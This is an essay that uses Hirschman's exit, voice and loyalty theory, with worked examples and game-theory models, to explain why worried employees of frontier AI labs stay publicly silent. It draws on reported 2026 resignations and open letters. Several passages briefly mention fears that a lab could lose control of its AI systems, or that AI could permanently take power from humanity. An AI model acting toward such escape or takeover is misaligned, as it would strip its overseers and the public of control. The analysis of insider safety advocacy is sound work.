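# Exit, voice and loyalty: why safety-minded employees of AI labs stay publicly silent

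## Exit, voice, loyalty and the employees in question

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think those systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some of them say so to colleagues and managers but not in public. The economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) provides terms for studying this behaviour. In Hirschman's account, a person unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change its conduct by speaking up or applying pressure (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave and usually more willing to use voice. Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, citizens and members of associations, so applying his scheme to employees of AI companies requires some adjustments. The largest concerns the choice between objecting inside the company and objecting outside it.

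Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, described this pattern in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how common the habit is. Not all concerned employees stay silent, as two researchers who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior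 employees are generally more worried.

### Hirschman's book

The book, subtitled *Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*, grew partly out of a mistake that the historian Jeremy Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely*. Hirschman had studied World Bank projects in the 1960s, and his 1966 field notes from Nigeria were full of complaints from farmers about freight rates and from merchants about cheating tax collectors. He gave these complaints little weight in a hopeful analysis. Soon afterwards, civil war broke out in Biafra. Dismayed at having missed the evidence in his own notes, Hirschman took up a fellowship at Stanford to look for an explanation. There he heard the psychologist Serge Moscovici on how small groups sway majorities. He also corresponded with Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who had used testimony from lawsuits to attack the safety of the Chevrolet Corvair.

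A declining public school shows how the terms work. An unhappy parent can move the child to a private school, which is exit, or complain to the head teacher or the school board, which is voice. When a parent leaves, the school learns that something is wrong but not what. A parent who complains can name the problem, such as a mathematics class that has had no regular teacher since autumn. Loyalty leads a parent who could afford the private school to keep the child enrolled and go to the board meeting instead. Hirschman observed that the parents who care most about quality, and who could best explain where the school had failed, tend to leave. The school then loses its best critics, and because public money pays for it, their departure gives it little financial reason to change.

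Adelman treats loyalty as a third option alongside exit and voice, a sort of default, and considers it the weakest part of the theory. It is clearer to use the word only for attachment to the organization, since a person can stay in a job for the salary or out of habit without feeling loyal. Hirschman drew a diagram of how this attachment affects when people leave.

### How employees differ from customers

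Unlike a parent or a shopper, who uses what an organisation makes, an employee helps to make it. Researchers who stay at an AI company while fearing its products help to build them. If they leave, the company loses their skill and knowledge rather than a sale.

Employees also tend to lose more by leaving than customers do. In a follow-up to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) conceded that the book had taken free exit too much for granted because it concentrated on consumer purchases. His example was a firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs. Switching suppliers would mean repeating all that teaching, so the firm has good reason to complain first. A job is closer to that arrangement than to buying groceries, since someone who leaves an organisation can lose money, friends, standing or influence.

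The harm is also different, because a researcher who quits over the fear that AI might kill everyone is in just as much danger after resigning, whereas parents who find a better school have solved the problem for their own child. Such a harm is a public evil, meaning one that falls on everyone in a community, including those who have left the organisation causing it.

Hirschman's essay also predicts that people will respond to a decline in a food's taste by changing brands, and to a health hazard by protesting. Similarly, he expected ugly car design to lead to exit and safety faults to lead to voice. His reason was that some people sometimes find campaigning on a matter of public interest rewarding in itself, so the effort no longer feels like a burden. He also expected and recommended voice where producers do not know how to supply what people want, because they can learn from a detailed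 complaint but not from a silent departure. Both conditions seem to hold at the AI companies, since the worry is about public safety and, by Hubinger's account, his own employer has no finished plan for the central technical problem.

On this reasoning, we would expect worried employees to speak up. But Hirschman noted that people who want a policy often keep quiet in the hope that somebody else will do the work of getting it. Apparent apathy may therefore be strong interest combined with a wish for a free ride. The employees' public silence could also fit the prediction if they speak up often but choose their listeners.

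### Internal voice and public voice

Internal voice is addressed to colleagues, managers or the board, and public voice to the press, legislators, regulators or the general public. A manager can postpone a product launch next week, which a legislator usually cannot, but a legislator can bind every competing company at once. Both kinds of voice put the complaint before people who control the speaker's pay and projects, and public voice may also damage the company.

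Research on speaking up at work mostly concerns speaking up within organisations. Morrison's (2014) review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines upward voice as voluntarily telling someone higher in the organisation about suggestions, concerns, problems or opinions, and silence as withholding them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) similarly reports interviews with 40 employees, most of whom had at some point had a concern and not raised it with a boss. By this standard, an engineer who regularly warns the chief executive is not silent, even if nobody outside the company hears about it. The findings may still help to explain public silence, but the research did not measure it.

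Leaving and speaking are also separate choices. In *Review Article* (1974), a detailed critique of the book's internal logic, the political theorist Brian Barry objected, among other things, that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one. A member decides whether to exit and whether to use voice, and can do both or neither. Dividing voice by audience gives six combinations.

| | Stays | Leaves |
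|---|---|---|
| **No voice** | Has a concern and tells nobody | Resigns without giving the reason |
| **Internal voice only** | Argues with managers and says nothing outside | Objects before resigning and says nothing outside afterwards |
| **Public voice** | Hubinger and Marks in September 2026 | Coxon in September 2026 |

One of Adelman's examples shows that exit can happen without public voice. James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defense secretary, had deep disagreements with the president that were widely known in Washington. He resigned in late 2018 but refrained from criticising Trump in public until June 2020.

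### What counts as public silence

Hirschman's scheme has no separate category for employees who stay, argue inside the company and say nothing outside it. An observer who hears no complaint might assume they are content or loyal. "Public silence" is the better term, meaning that someone has a relevant concern and doesn't state it outside the company, whatever they say inside.

Silence in this sense is about a particular concern, so someone can be outspoken about one matter and silent about another. A researcher might tell a newspaper that AI could end humanity but never mention that their own team had cut short a safety test. Softened speech is partial silence. The executives Coxon described talk to the press about risk but, if he is right, don't say how frightened they are.

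Employees who agree with their company can look the same from outside as those who are withholding criticism. An employee who has weighed the dangers and thinks the company is right to continue has no criticism to withhold. Fortune (2026) described one theory that leads people to this view: no rival will act as responsibly as their own company, so it has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Someone who accepts this theory can be very frightened of AI and still approve of their employer. If they hide that fear, they are publicly silent, but they are not hiding any disagreement with the company.

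Employees who don't know about a problem are not silent in the relevant sense either. Morrison makes the same point about people in the workplace who have nothing to say. Because large companies divide up their work, an engineer on a consumer product may never learn how a safety evaluation went.

Employees have good reason to keep some secrets, such as customers' data, the details of an unfixed security hole, and the files that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. Withholding these does not count as public silence as long as the employee could state the worry without them. A researcher can say that testing is too hurried without publishing the tests. The line is harder to draw when the worry is itself the secret, as when a researcher has watched an unreleased model do something alarming. Employers and employees also disagree about where to draw it. In a 2024 open letter, current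 and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

Public silence is hard to count because outsiders can't observe concerns that employees haven't expressed. Much of the evidence comes from people who eventually spoke, and they may differ from colleagues who never did.

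### Who the employees are and what they know

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. The employees in question work at these labs and think that what their employer builds could do very serious harm. Some research safety full time, while others train models, write software or run parts of the business.

Two open letters give a rough idea of how many employees will speak publicly, and about what. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 letter, warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction. Time counted thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, some current employees and some former. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

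The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all working at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher total.

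So lab employees do sometimes speak in public about the risks of AI, but the letters had different targets. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter accused AI companies of putting money ahead of oversight. The more than 1,100 signatories of the 2026 letter asked a government to prepare for a slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed alongside them. AI changed in the two years between the letters, and opinion inside the labs may have changed too, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. But it fits the idea that public voice carries much less risk for employees when management shares their view than when they are complaining about management.

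These employees' public statements matter because they know things outsiders don't. The 2024 signatories wrote, in the text reproduced by Quartz, that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" and strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. That information covers what the systems can and cannot do and, according to Digital Trends' summary of the complaint, the harm they could cause. Staff also see unreleased models. Axios' reporters, who had talked with dozens of insiders over several months, gave this as a reason to take the September 2026 warnings seriously, though they also called those warnings vague and impossible to validate in the same article.

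Both judgments are reasonable. An insider who says only that they are afraid passes on an informed opinion, but gives a legislator nothing to check. The test result behind the fear would be far more useful, but it is also what an employer is most likely to treat as confidential.

Money affects both what insiders say and how outsiders hear it. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their own valuations, and many employees own or expect shares. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that promised shares at Anthropic take six months to vest, or become the employee's own, and that he had left after four. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had made employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company.

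## How loyalty delays leaving and changes speaking

In the seventh chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman used loyalty to explain why some people who could leave stay and argue instead. This needed explaining because he had argued earlier in the book that easy exit drives out voice, since people who can easily leave have little reason to argue.

He wrote that when exit is available, whether members use voice depends on how willing they are to give up the certain benefit of leaving for an uncertain chance that things will improve there, and on how much influence they think they have over the organisation.

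For example, suppose a researcher rates her job at a frontier lab at 20 now, and at 100 if the lab fixed its safety problems. She rates a university job at 40. If she thinks her objections have a one-in-five chance of succeeding, staying to object is worth 36 on average, so she leaves. At three in ten, staying is worth 44, so she stays. Loyalty can also make her stay at one-in-five odds. If she adds 10 points for remaining with colleagues and a project she cares about, staying is worth 46.

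Attachment and influence also reinforce each other. Hirschman observed that attached members look for ways to become influential, especially when they think the organisation is going wrong, and that influential members tend to grow fond of it. At a frontier lab, this would make senior researchers the most likely to stay and argue. They may also overestimate their influence, because anyone who wants to stay has a motive to believe that managers are listening.

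Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it delays the exit of the members who care most about quality, who would otherwise leave first. This gives the organisation time to recover, much as a tariff gives a young industry time to grow. He thought loyalty did the most good where it looked least rational, when a member could easily switch to a similar organisation. Frontier labs are fairly close to this case, since a safety researcher can do similar work at several of them. A lab whose staff felt no attachment could therefore lose its critics quickly.

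A loyal member need not have any personal influence, but must expect somebody or something to put matters right eventually. Hirschman's example was the slogan "our country, right or wrong", which would make no sense to someone who expected the country to do wrong forever. By this standard, some of the people who stay at AI labs are not loyal. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes Coxon's remarks to Time about the colleagues he left behind at Anthropic. He said many had accepted that the race to build powerful AI was happening, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Employees who think they have almost no influence over where the industry is going have little reason to use voice about it. They may be staying for the salary, because the work interests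 them, or because every other lab looks the same.

### The curve of growing disagreement

The first figure in Hirschman's book plots the amount of effective voice against a member's growing disagreement with an organisation. The curve rises gently at first, because small disagreements lead to small complaints. It then reaches a point Hirschman labelled XAL, for exit in the absence of loyalty, where a member with no attachment to the organisation would leave.

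A loyal member stays past XAL, the point at which they would have left if they didn't care about the organisation. Until then, they had no better place to be, but past it, staying is painful. Hirschman mentioned that German Communists unhappy with the party line used to speak of *Bauchschmerzen*, or stomach ache. Since loyalty keeps the member from ending the discomfort by leaving, they try harder to change the organisation, which is why the curve kinks upwards at XAL.

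As disagreement grows further, the member starts to think about leaving and says so. The curve jumps straight up at this point, TX (the threat of exit), because managers who could ignore the complaint must now consider losing the person who makes it, even though the complaint itself may not have changed. If nothing improves, loyalty eventually no longer keeps the member from leaving, and they exit at the point XWL (exit with loyalty).

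Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, tests new models for dangerous abilities at a frontier lab. Her team used to have six weeks to test each model. When managers cut this to four, she grumbles in a meeting. When they cut it to three, a colleague who shares her opinions but feels no loyalty to the company leaves for a university job, which is exit in the absence of loyalty (XAL). Ruth would also be happier at the university, but she helped build the testing team and believes in the lab's stated mission. She stays and sleeps badly. She writes memos, asks to see the head of research and persuades two other teams to back her. Then the lab releases a model before her tests are finished, and she tells the head of research that she will resign if it happens again, which is the threat of exit (TX). It happens again two releases later, and she resigns, which is exit with loyalty (XWL).

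On a disagreement scale from 0 to 10, the colleague might leave at 4, while Ruth threatens to leave at 7 and leaves at 9. Hirschman suggested measuring loyalty either from XAL (4) to TX (7), which is 3 points for Ruth, or from XAL to XWL (9), which is 5. The shorter distance covers the period in which she is unhappy but doesn't consider leaving. The two points between her threat and her resignation may matter most to the lab, because that is when she can use the threat of leaving. An employee who wrote loyal memos and then resigned without warning would never have used that threat.

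Ruth uses only internal voice before resigning. Hirschman's axis measures how much voice a member uses, not who hears it, so an employee can pass through both the kink and the jump without speaking outside the company. The theory therefore predicts that loyal employees will speak up more as things get worse, but not that the public will hear them.

### Unnoticed decline, costly entry and costly exit

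Hirschman also described a variant, unconscious loyalty, in which the member doesn't notice the organisation's decline. An outside observer would say the member ought to protest or leave, but the member feels no discontent and so does neither.

Bengio writes that for a long time he minimised colleagues' arguments that their field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, and he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. His attachment was to a field of research rather than an employer, but a lab employee could reason the same way. Such an employee would have no concern to withhold, but could suddenly develop one, as Bengio did.

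This kind of blindness is more likely when joining a group takes a large sacrifice. People who have spent a lot of money or effort to join, or endured humiliation, don't want to discover that the group is going bad, so they are slow to notice and slow to complain. Psychologists had already found in experiments that a harsh initiation can make people like a group more. Hirschman added that once members admit there is a problem, those who sacrificed most to get in will fight hardest to fix it, because they want to prove that joining was worth it. On this view, the sacrifice delays voice and then intensifies it, but doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount.

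A researcher may have spent six years on a doctorate and beaten hundreds of applicants to get into a frontier lab, so this pattern of late but determined objection could apply there. But the delay could be dangerous. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any living human. If he is right, determined objection in year three would come too late to do much good.

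In the remaining variation, members face a severe penalty for leaving. Hirschman had in mind families, tribes, churches and nations, and also gangs and totalitarian parties. Members try not to think about leaving, and they don't threaten to leave in case the threat brings on the penalty. On the diagram, the point at which members threaten to leave (TX) moves towards the point at which they leave (XWL), and may disappear. The organisation has then deprived its members of one of their best ways to influence it. At an AI company, losing share grants on resignation can be a penalty of this kind.

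People may also use voice more when leaving is hard. In his 1974 follow-up, Hirschman discussed a 1966 survey in which the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents of Columbus, Ohio, about problems in their neighbourhoods and whether they planned to move or to seek improvements through politics. Black residents were more likely to choose voice than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman's explanation was that housing segregation made it harder for them to move. So people who can't easily leave may complain more, even though they can't credibly threaten to leave if they are ignored. This suggests that employees who would lose a great deal by resigning from a lab will write many critical memos but rarely threaten to quit.

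### The public-evil argument

Members may stay because they are attached to the organisation or because they would lose something personally by leaving. Towards the end of the chapter, Hirschman also considered members who stay because of what would happen to the organisation without them. This reason applies only if a member's departure would make the organisation worse and the member would still care what it did afterwards.

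Neither condition holds for an ordinary purchase. Someone who stops buying a brand of car has no effect on the next model and doesn't mind if it is bad. But people cannot fully leave a public good or a public evil. Hirschman noted that even parents who choose a private school have not fully left public education, because they and their children still live in a society that the public schools help to shape.

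For a member of an organisation that produces a public evil, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If I leave, the organisation will get worse.
2. I will suffer from what it does whether I leave or not.
3. Leaving could therefore make me worse off, even if I hate being here.
4. As the organisation declines, the harm it can do increases.
5. So the further it declines, the stronger my reason to stay.

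Customers usually leave a restaurant as it gets worse, but a member who accepts this argument becomes less able to leave as the organization gets worse.

People at frontier labs seem likely to reason this way. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. Many safety researchers he knows want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are caught in a race. They see a risk of taking part in enormous harm if they continue, but expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop.

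### Whether leaving makes a lab worse

One objection to resigning, often called the replacement objection, is that someone less conscientious will take the job, so the lab will build the same models at the same speed with one fewer person inside who cares about the danger.

This argument works only if the replacement is as good at the job as the person who left and less worried about it. Otherwise the conclusion changes, and it also depends on what the job was.

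| The person leaving | Replacement equally skilled and equally worried | Replacement equally skilled but less worried | No adequate replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trains more powerful models** | Little change | Same speed, less caution | Slower development |
| **Tests models for danger** | Little change | Same tests, less pressure to act on them | Weaker tests |

An engineer who trains models and whom the lab couldn't replace would slow it down by leaving. If that engineer thinks the lab is moving too fast, leaving would improve things, so the public-evil argument for staying fails. The argument is more plausible for a safety tester, whose departure would affect the lab differently. It doesn't apply to someone who is sure that a person just like them would take their place, because their leaving would make no difference.

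Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 are seriously worried about catastrophe. If 100 of the worried ones resign and the lab hires 100 replacements, of whom only 5 are worried, the worried share falls from 20% to 10.5%. If the lab can't hire anyone, the share falls to about 11% and the lab is a tenth smaller. The loss of caution is nearly the same either way, so replacement mainly determines whether the resignations also slow the lab down.

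People who favour staying think resigning does more harm than good, even when it slows the lab. Colleagues influence one another's beliefs, and an organisation where nobody argues that the product might kill everyone will gradually take the idea less seriously. If the worried employees left every lab, development might happen a little later, but the labs would disclose fewer problems and press governments less to regulate them.

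The case for staying is weaker if cautious employees aren't changing much. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argues that safety efforts inside the companies aren't doing enough to slow the race, partly because they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. If managers overrule cautious employees whenever it matters, a lab loses less when they leave than you would expect from the number who go.

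People who make the replacement objection also often leave out what the leaver does next. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and Bengio wants researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. The fair comparison is between a lab with the worried employee and a lab with the replacement plus whatever the worried employee achieves elsewhere. The result will be different for someone who moves to a rival lab. Hirschman pointed out that when dissatisfied customers circulate among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and may never learn that anybody is unhappy. Researchers who move from lab to lab could have the same effect.

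In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, a later article on societies without a central state, Hirschman (1978) suggested another reason why leaving might fail to improve an organisation. He had little direct evidence, but guessed that when members of a band of foragers or farmers leave because of a quarrel, those who remain are probably just glad to see them go. A band that loses members to a better-run neighbour has more reason to improve. By analogy, managers who are tired of arguing with a safety researcher may feel relieved when the researcher resigns, but might worry if they lost the same researcher to a lab with better safety practices.

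Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had a different effect, at least on his colleagues. People had left AI labs with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the public support from important staff still at the company was new. Benton had planned to explain his own departure later, but decided to say more that week because of Coxon. So one person's public exit encouraged others to speak publicly, including people who had stayed and one who had already left. The replacement objection misses this effect because it considers only the vacancy a resignation creates. This is only one case, though, and the colleagues' support does not show whether Anthropic's managers changed any decision because of it.

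Leaders of AI companies apply the same reasoning to whole companies. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) summarises their position as the belief that they cannot stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. A careful company that dropped out would leave the field to less careful ones, which might welcome the chance to hire its staff. So8res calls this an excuse, but does not claim to know for certain whether building the technology on those terms is moral. So8res argues more firmly that people who take on the responsibility of building superintelligence have an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

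That condition seems right for individual employees as well. Someone who stays because a replacement would care less is claiming that their caring makes a difference. If they never object to anything, it is hard to see what the lab would lose by replacing them with someone less worried. The replacement objection can therefore justify staying only if the employee speaks up somewhere, whether inside the lab or in public.

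### Whether the leaver still suffers the harm

The claim that people who leave suffer the harm anyway is easier to defend. It holds for human extinction and for the outcome Benton fears, in which AI systems permanently take power away from humanity. Smaller harms spread less evenly. A data leak hurts the people whose data it exposes, and a bad product launch mainly hurts the company, so an employee who resigns over either may well escape the harm.

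But people who stay at a lab risk causing a catastrophe as well as suffering one. Benton's colleagues worry about participating in enormous harm, and resigning does end any further participation. So exit can address part of an employee's worry even when it doesn't protect them. How much weight this deserves is a moral question. Someone who cares only about outcomes might give it none, while someone who thinks it is wrong to help build something so dangerous might consider it decisive.

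Everyone else on earth is exposed to the same catastrophe, so exposure alone can't be a reason to work at a lab. The argument holds only if this employee can do more about the danger from inside than from anywhere else. Hirschman saw that people who leave in this situation still care what happens, so they have reason to resign in protest and carry on the fight from outside. They have to decide where they would be more effective.

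### Whether leaving gets harder as things get worse

Hirschman's paradoxical conclusion that decline makes it harder to leave depends on the member keeping their influence. The harm an insider can prevent depends on the size of the danger and on how much of it they can remove. Suppose a lab creates a 1% chance of catastrophe and one senior researcher can reduce that by a tenth. Staying then lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance rises to 5% and the researcher keeps the same influence, staying lowers it by 0.5 points, five times as much, and the reason to stay has grown as Hirschman described. But if managers have meanwhile stopped listening and the researcher can reduce the danger by only a hundredth, staying lowers the chance by 0.05 points, half the original amount, even though the lab has become five times as dangerous.

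At AI companies, growing danger and employees' shrinking influence may well have the same cause. Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. A company under more of this pressure would probably build riskier systems and listen less to employees who want to slow down. An alarming accident could instead increase those employees' influence, if managers suddenly needed the people who understood what had gone wrong. An employee who relies on the public-evil argument therefore has to keep checking both how bad things are and how much influence they have.

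The argument also has no stopping point. Each new failure by the lab becomes another reason to stay, so someone who fully accepts the argument will never reach XWL. The prospect of a public evil can also weaken the threat of exit, much as a heavy penalty for leaving can. If Ruth believes that her resignation would make a catastrophe more likely, and the head of research knows she believes it, her threat to resign after the next rushed release is not very convincing.

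She would still have her voice, and Hirschman's other work suggests she would use it vigorously. His 1974 paper discussed the party members farthest from the political centre, who have no other party to go to. These members helped Barry Goldwater and George McGovern win their parties' US presidential nominations in 1964 and 1972, although a standard model of elections implied that parties could safely ignore them. Hirschman's explanation was that people with nowhere to go use voice with special energy. Nobody can leave a world that contains dangerous AI, so if the political case carries over, employees who believe they are trapped in this way should be among the loudest critics of their companies.

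### Opportunism and the decisive moment

Hirschman wrote that people who reason like this are usually trying to justify their opportunism. But he reluctantly admitted that their behaviour can be valuable when an organisation is able to inflict the worst public evils. He was thinking of the most powerful and least responsible states. The more dangerous the course such a state takes, he argued, the more the world needs a few of its wiser officials to have been too spineless to resign, so that they are still there and influential when the crisis comes. This only works if their silence turns into voice at the decisive moment.

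Hirschman wrote in 1974 that everyone in politics is moved partly by ideas and partly by rewards, and that similar mixtures lie behind resignations from public office. A lab employee may sincerely believe that their presence makes a catastrophe less likely and also enjoy being very well paid. The pay doesn't show that the belief is false, but it gives the employee a reason to accept weak arguments for it. A careful employee would therefore want evidence, such as a release they managed to delay or a test the lab ran only because they insisted. James Thomson, a former US official, called the related habit of staying silent now to keep one's influence for later the "effectiveness trap".

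The case for waiting depends on whether an insider could raise the alarm when it mattered. In its favour, Benton points out that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and an employee might then be the only person able and willing to tell anyone. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is somewhat sympathetic to this plan but gives three reasons to doubt it. The first is that the employee may lack access to the relevant information. Labs know that staff may leak, so the author expects them to reserve the most important information for senior researchers and to tighten the restrictions as the stakes rise. A junior engineer who stays for years to be present at the critical moment may therefore know nothing about it when it comes.

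The essay's second doubt is that an insider can raise a public alarm only once, because they are likely to lose their access, if not their job, afterwards. This gives them a strong incentive to wait for something bigger, and they may wait until it is too late. The remaining doubt is that outsiders will act on an alarm only if it is clear what has happened and why it matters.

Clarity may be the hardest problem, because decline is often gradual. Ruth's lab cut her testing time from six weeks to four and then to three, and nothing happened along the way that would make a headline. An employee affected by unconscious loyalty might get used to each change in turn. Even one who saw the decline clearly could always reason that next month would be more decisive than this one.

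These doubts weaken the case for staying silent more than the case for staying. Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly while they were still employees, without waiting for a crisis. Even if the plan works, it needs only a few well-placed people at each lab, so it isn't a reason for hundreds to stay. An employee who plans to wait could write down now which events would make them speak, and give the list to someone they trust. Ruth's list might include a release that goes ahead after her team has found a serious danger. If that happened, she would find it harder to tell herself that it was too early to speak.

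## When a company has reason to listen

Hirschman's diagram shows when a loyal member such as Ruth threatens to resign, but not whether her managers will give way. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) analyzes both sides of such a dispute using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The paper is about a citizen and a government, but its model can also describe an employee and a lab.

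### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Before the game begins, the lab has taken something from Ruth, say three of her six weeks of testing time. The lost time counts as 1 point, both for her and for the lab. If she stays and says nothing, she scores 0. The moves come in this order:

1. Ruth resigns, objects, or stays and says nothing. The game continues only if she objects.
2. Her managers give the time back or ignore her.
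3. If they ignore her, she resigns or stays.

The outcome of the game depends on three numbers. E is what leaving is worth to Ruth, compared with staying on the new terms. L is what keeping her is worth to the lab. c is how much objecting would set her back, which could be an afternoon's work or a stalled career.

| What happens | Ruth's score | The lab's score |
|---|---|---|
| She resigns at once | E | 1 |
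| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She objects and the lab gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She objects, the lab ignores her, she resigns | E − c | 1 |
| She objects, the lab ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Both sides look ahead, so the game can be solved backwards from the last move. Suppose E is 0.4, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. If the managers ignored Ruth's objection, she would score 0.2 by resigning and −0.2 by staying, so she would resign. The managers can foresee this. They score 1 if they ignore her and lose her, and 1.5 if they give way and keep her, so they give way. Ruth therefore expects 0.8 from objecting, against 0.4 from resigning at once and 0 from silence, so she objects and gets her six weeks back.

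Changing one number at a time gives very different endings.

| Change to the example | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| L falls to 0.6 | Ruth resigns at once | The lab would rather keep the three weeks than keep her, so objecting is wasted effort |
| E falls to −0.3 | Ruth stays and says nothing | The managers know she won't leave, so they can ignore her and score 2.5 |
| E rises to 0.9 | Ruth resigns at once | The lab would give way, but her new job is better than a successful complaint |

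In the terms Clark and colleagues use, managers give way only if the member has a credible exit threat (E > 0) and the organisation depends on the member (L > 1). A researcher with five job offers gets nothing by complaining if the lab can easily do without her, and a researcher the lab could never replace gets nothing if everyone knows she won't leave.

This contradicts part of Hirschman's theory. He thought that party members with nowhere else to go would use voice with special energy, but in this game people who can't leave keep quiet because managers would ignore them. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa defends Hirschman's view, arguing that people without a way out have more reason to organise and that their complaints give rulers information beyond the fact that people are unhappy. The game rules this out by assuming that managers already know what they have taken and that they lose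 whatever Ruth gains.

Both assumptions can fail at a lab. The head of research may not know that the shorter tests missed a dangerous ability, and presumably doesn't want to release a model that has one. A memo from Ruth could then succeed without any threat. Hirschman would have expected this, since he was writing about organisations whose leaders want to fix problems they learn about. The game fits better when managers have understood the memo and decided to release the model anyway.

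### Two models of loyalty

Clark and his co-authors also use the word loyalty differently from Hirschman, who meant a feeling. They mean the act of accepting the loss and carrying on as before. The members who do this are powerless, feel no special attachment and don't expect things to improve. Barry called the same behaviour silent non-exit, and "staying silently" is clearer here than "loyalty".

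That feeling would still affect the game by making it more painful to leave. If Ruth's fondness for her team lowers E from 0.4 to −0.1, she can no longer credibly threaten to leave, and managers who know how she feels can ignore her. She would then stay silent because of her attachment, although Hirschman expected attachment to make people speak up.

An earlier model allows for both effects. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006), members and leaders divide a benefit worth 1, but the members can first organise, at a cost. If they organise, the two sides bargain and split evenly whatever they gain by staying together. Otherwise, the leaders offer the members just enough to stop them leaving.

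Suppose a lab's staff and leaders produce 1 together, but each side would get only 0.2 if the staff left. Unorganised staff get 0.2. Organised staff get 0.2 plus half of the 0.6 that a split would lose, which is 0.5. Organising uses up 0.25, leaving them with 0.25, so they organise. If rivals improve their offers so that leaving is worth 0.4 to the staff, a split would lose only 0.4. Organised staff would then get 0.6, or 0.35 after subtracting the 0.25, but unorganised staff would get 0.4, so they don't organise. Better offers elsewhere therefore strengthen staff who have already organised, but give staff less reason to organise in the first place.

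In general, members organise when the cost is less than half of what both sides together would lose through their departure. With q<sub>C</sub> for what the members get by leaving and q<sub>L</sub> for what the leaders are left with, the condition is

w < (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) / 2

where w is the cost of organising. If losing the staff would ruin the lab, so that q<sub>L</sub> is 0 rather than 0.2, even the staff with the better offers would organise, because they would end up with 0.45 instead of 0.4.

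Gehlbach treats loyalty as either an exit tax or a voice subsidy. An exit tax makes leaving feel worse. If it lowers the value of leaving from 0.4 back to 0.2, staff start to organise but end up worse off, with 0.25 rather than 0.4. A voice subsidy makes organising easier, perhaps because people feel a duty to speak up for the mission. If it lowers the burden of organising from 0.25 to 0.1, staff whose outside offers are still worth 0.4 will organise and end up with 0.5. Loyalty encourages voice in both cases, as Hirschman claimed, but only the voice subsidy helps the people who speak.

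In this model, leaders always want to make voice harder, but they may not want to make exit harder, because members who can't leave will accept less but also have more to gain by organising. The East German government let some of its loudest opponents emigrate, while keeping protest dangerous for everyone who stayed.

### What an observer can learn from silence

In the basic game, the lab has already taken Ruth's testing time. Clark and his co-authors add an opening move in which the lab decides whether to take it at all. If the lab knows that it depends on Ruth and that she could leave, it can expect to give the time back once she complains. Cutting the time would then gain it nothing and add a complaint to deal with, so it leaves the time alone and Ruth never has anything to complain about.

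The most powerful members may therefore be the quietest. One example in the article is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto is *Esse non Videri* ("To be, not to be seen") and who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

Imagine three safety researchers at different labs, none of whom has complained about testing time:

- Anna's lab cut her testing time to three weeks, and she thinks three weeks is plenty.
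- Ben's lab made the same cut, which he thinks is reckless, but nobody else would hire him and his managers know it.
- Chloe's managers planned the cut but dropped it because they thought she would resign.

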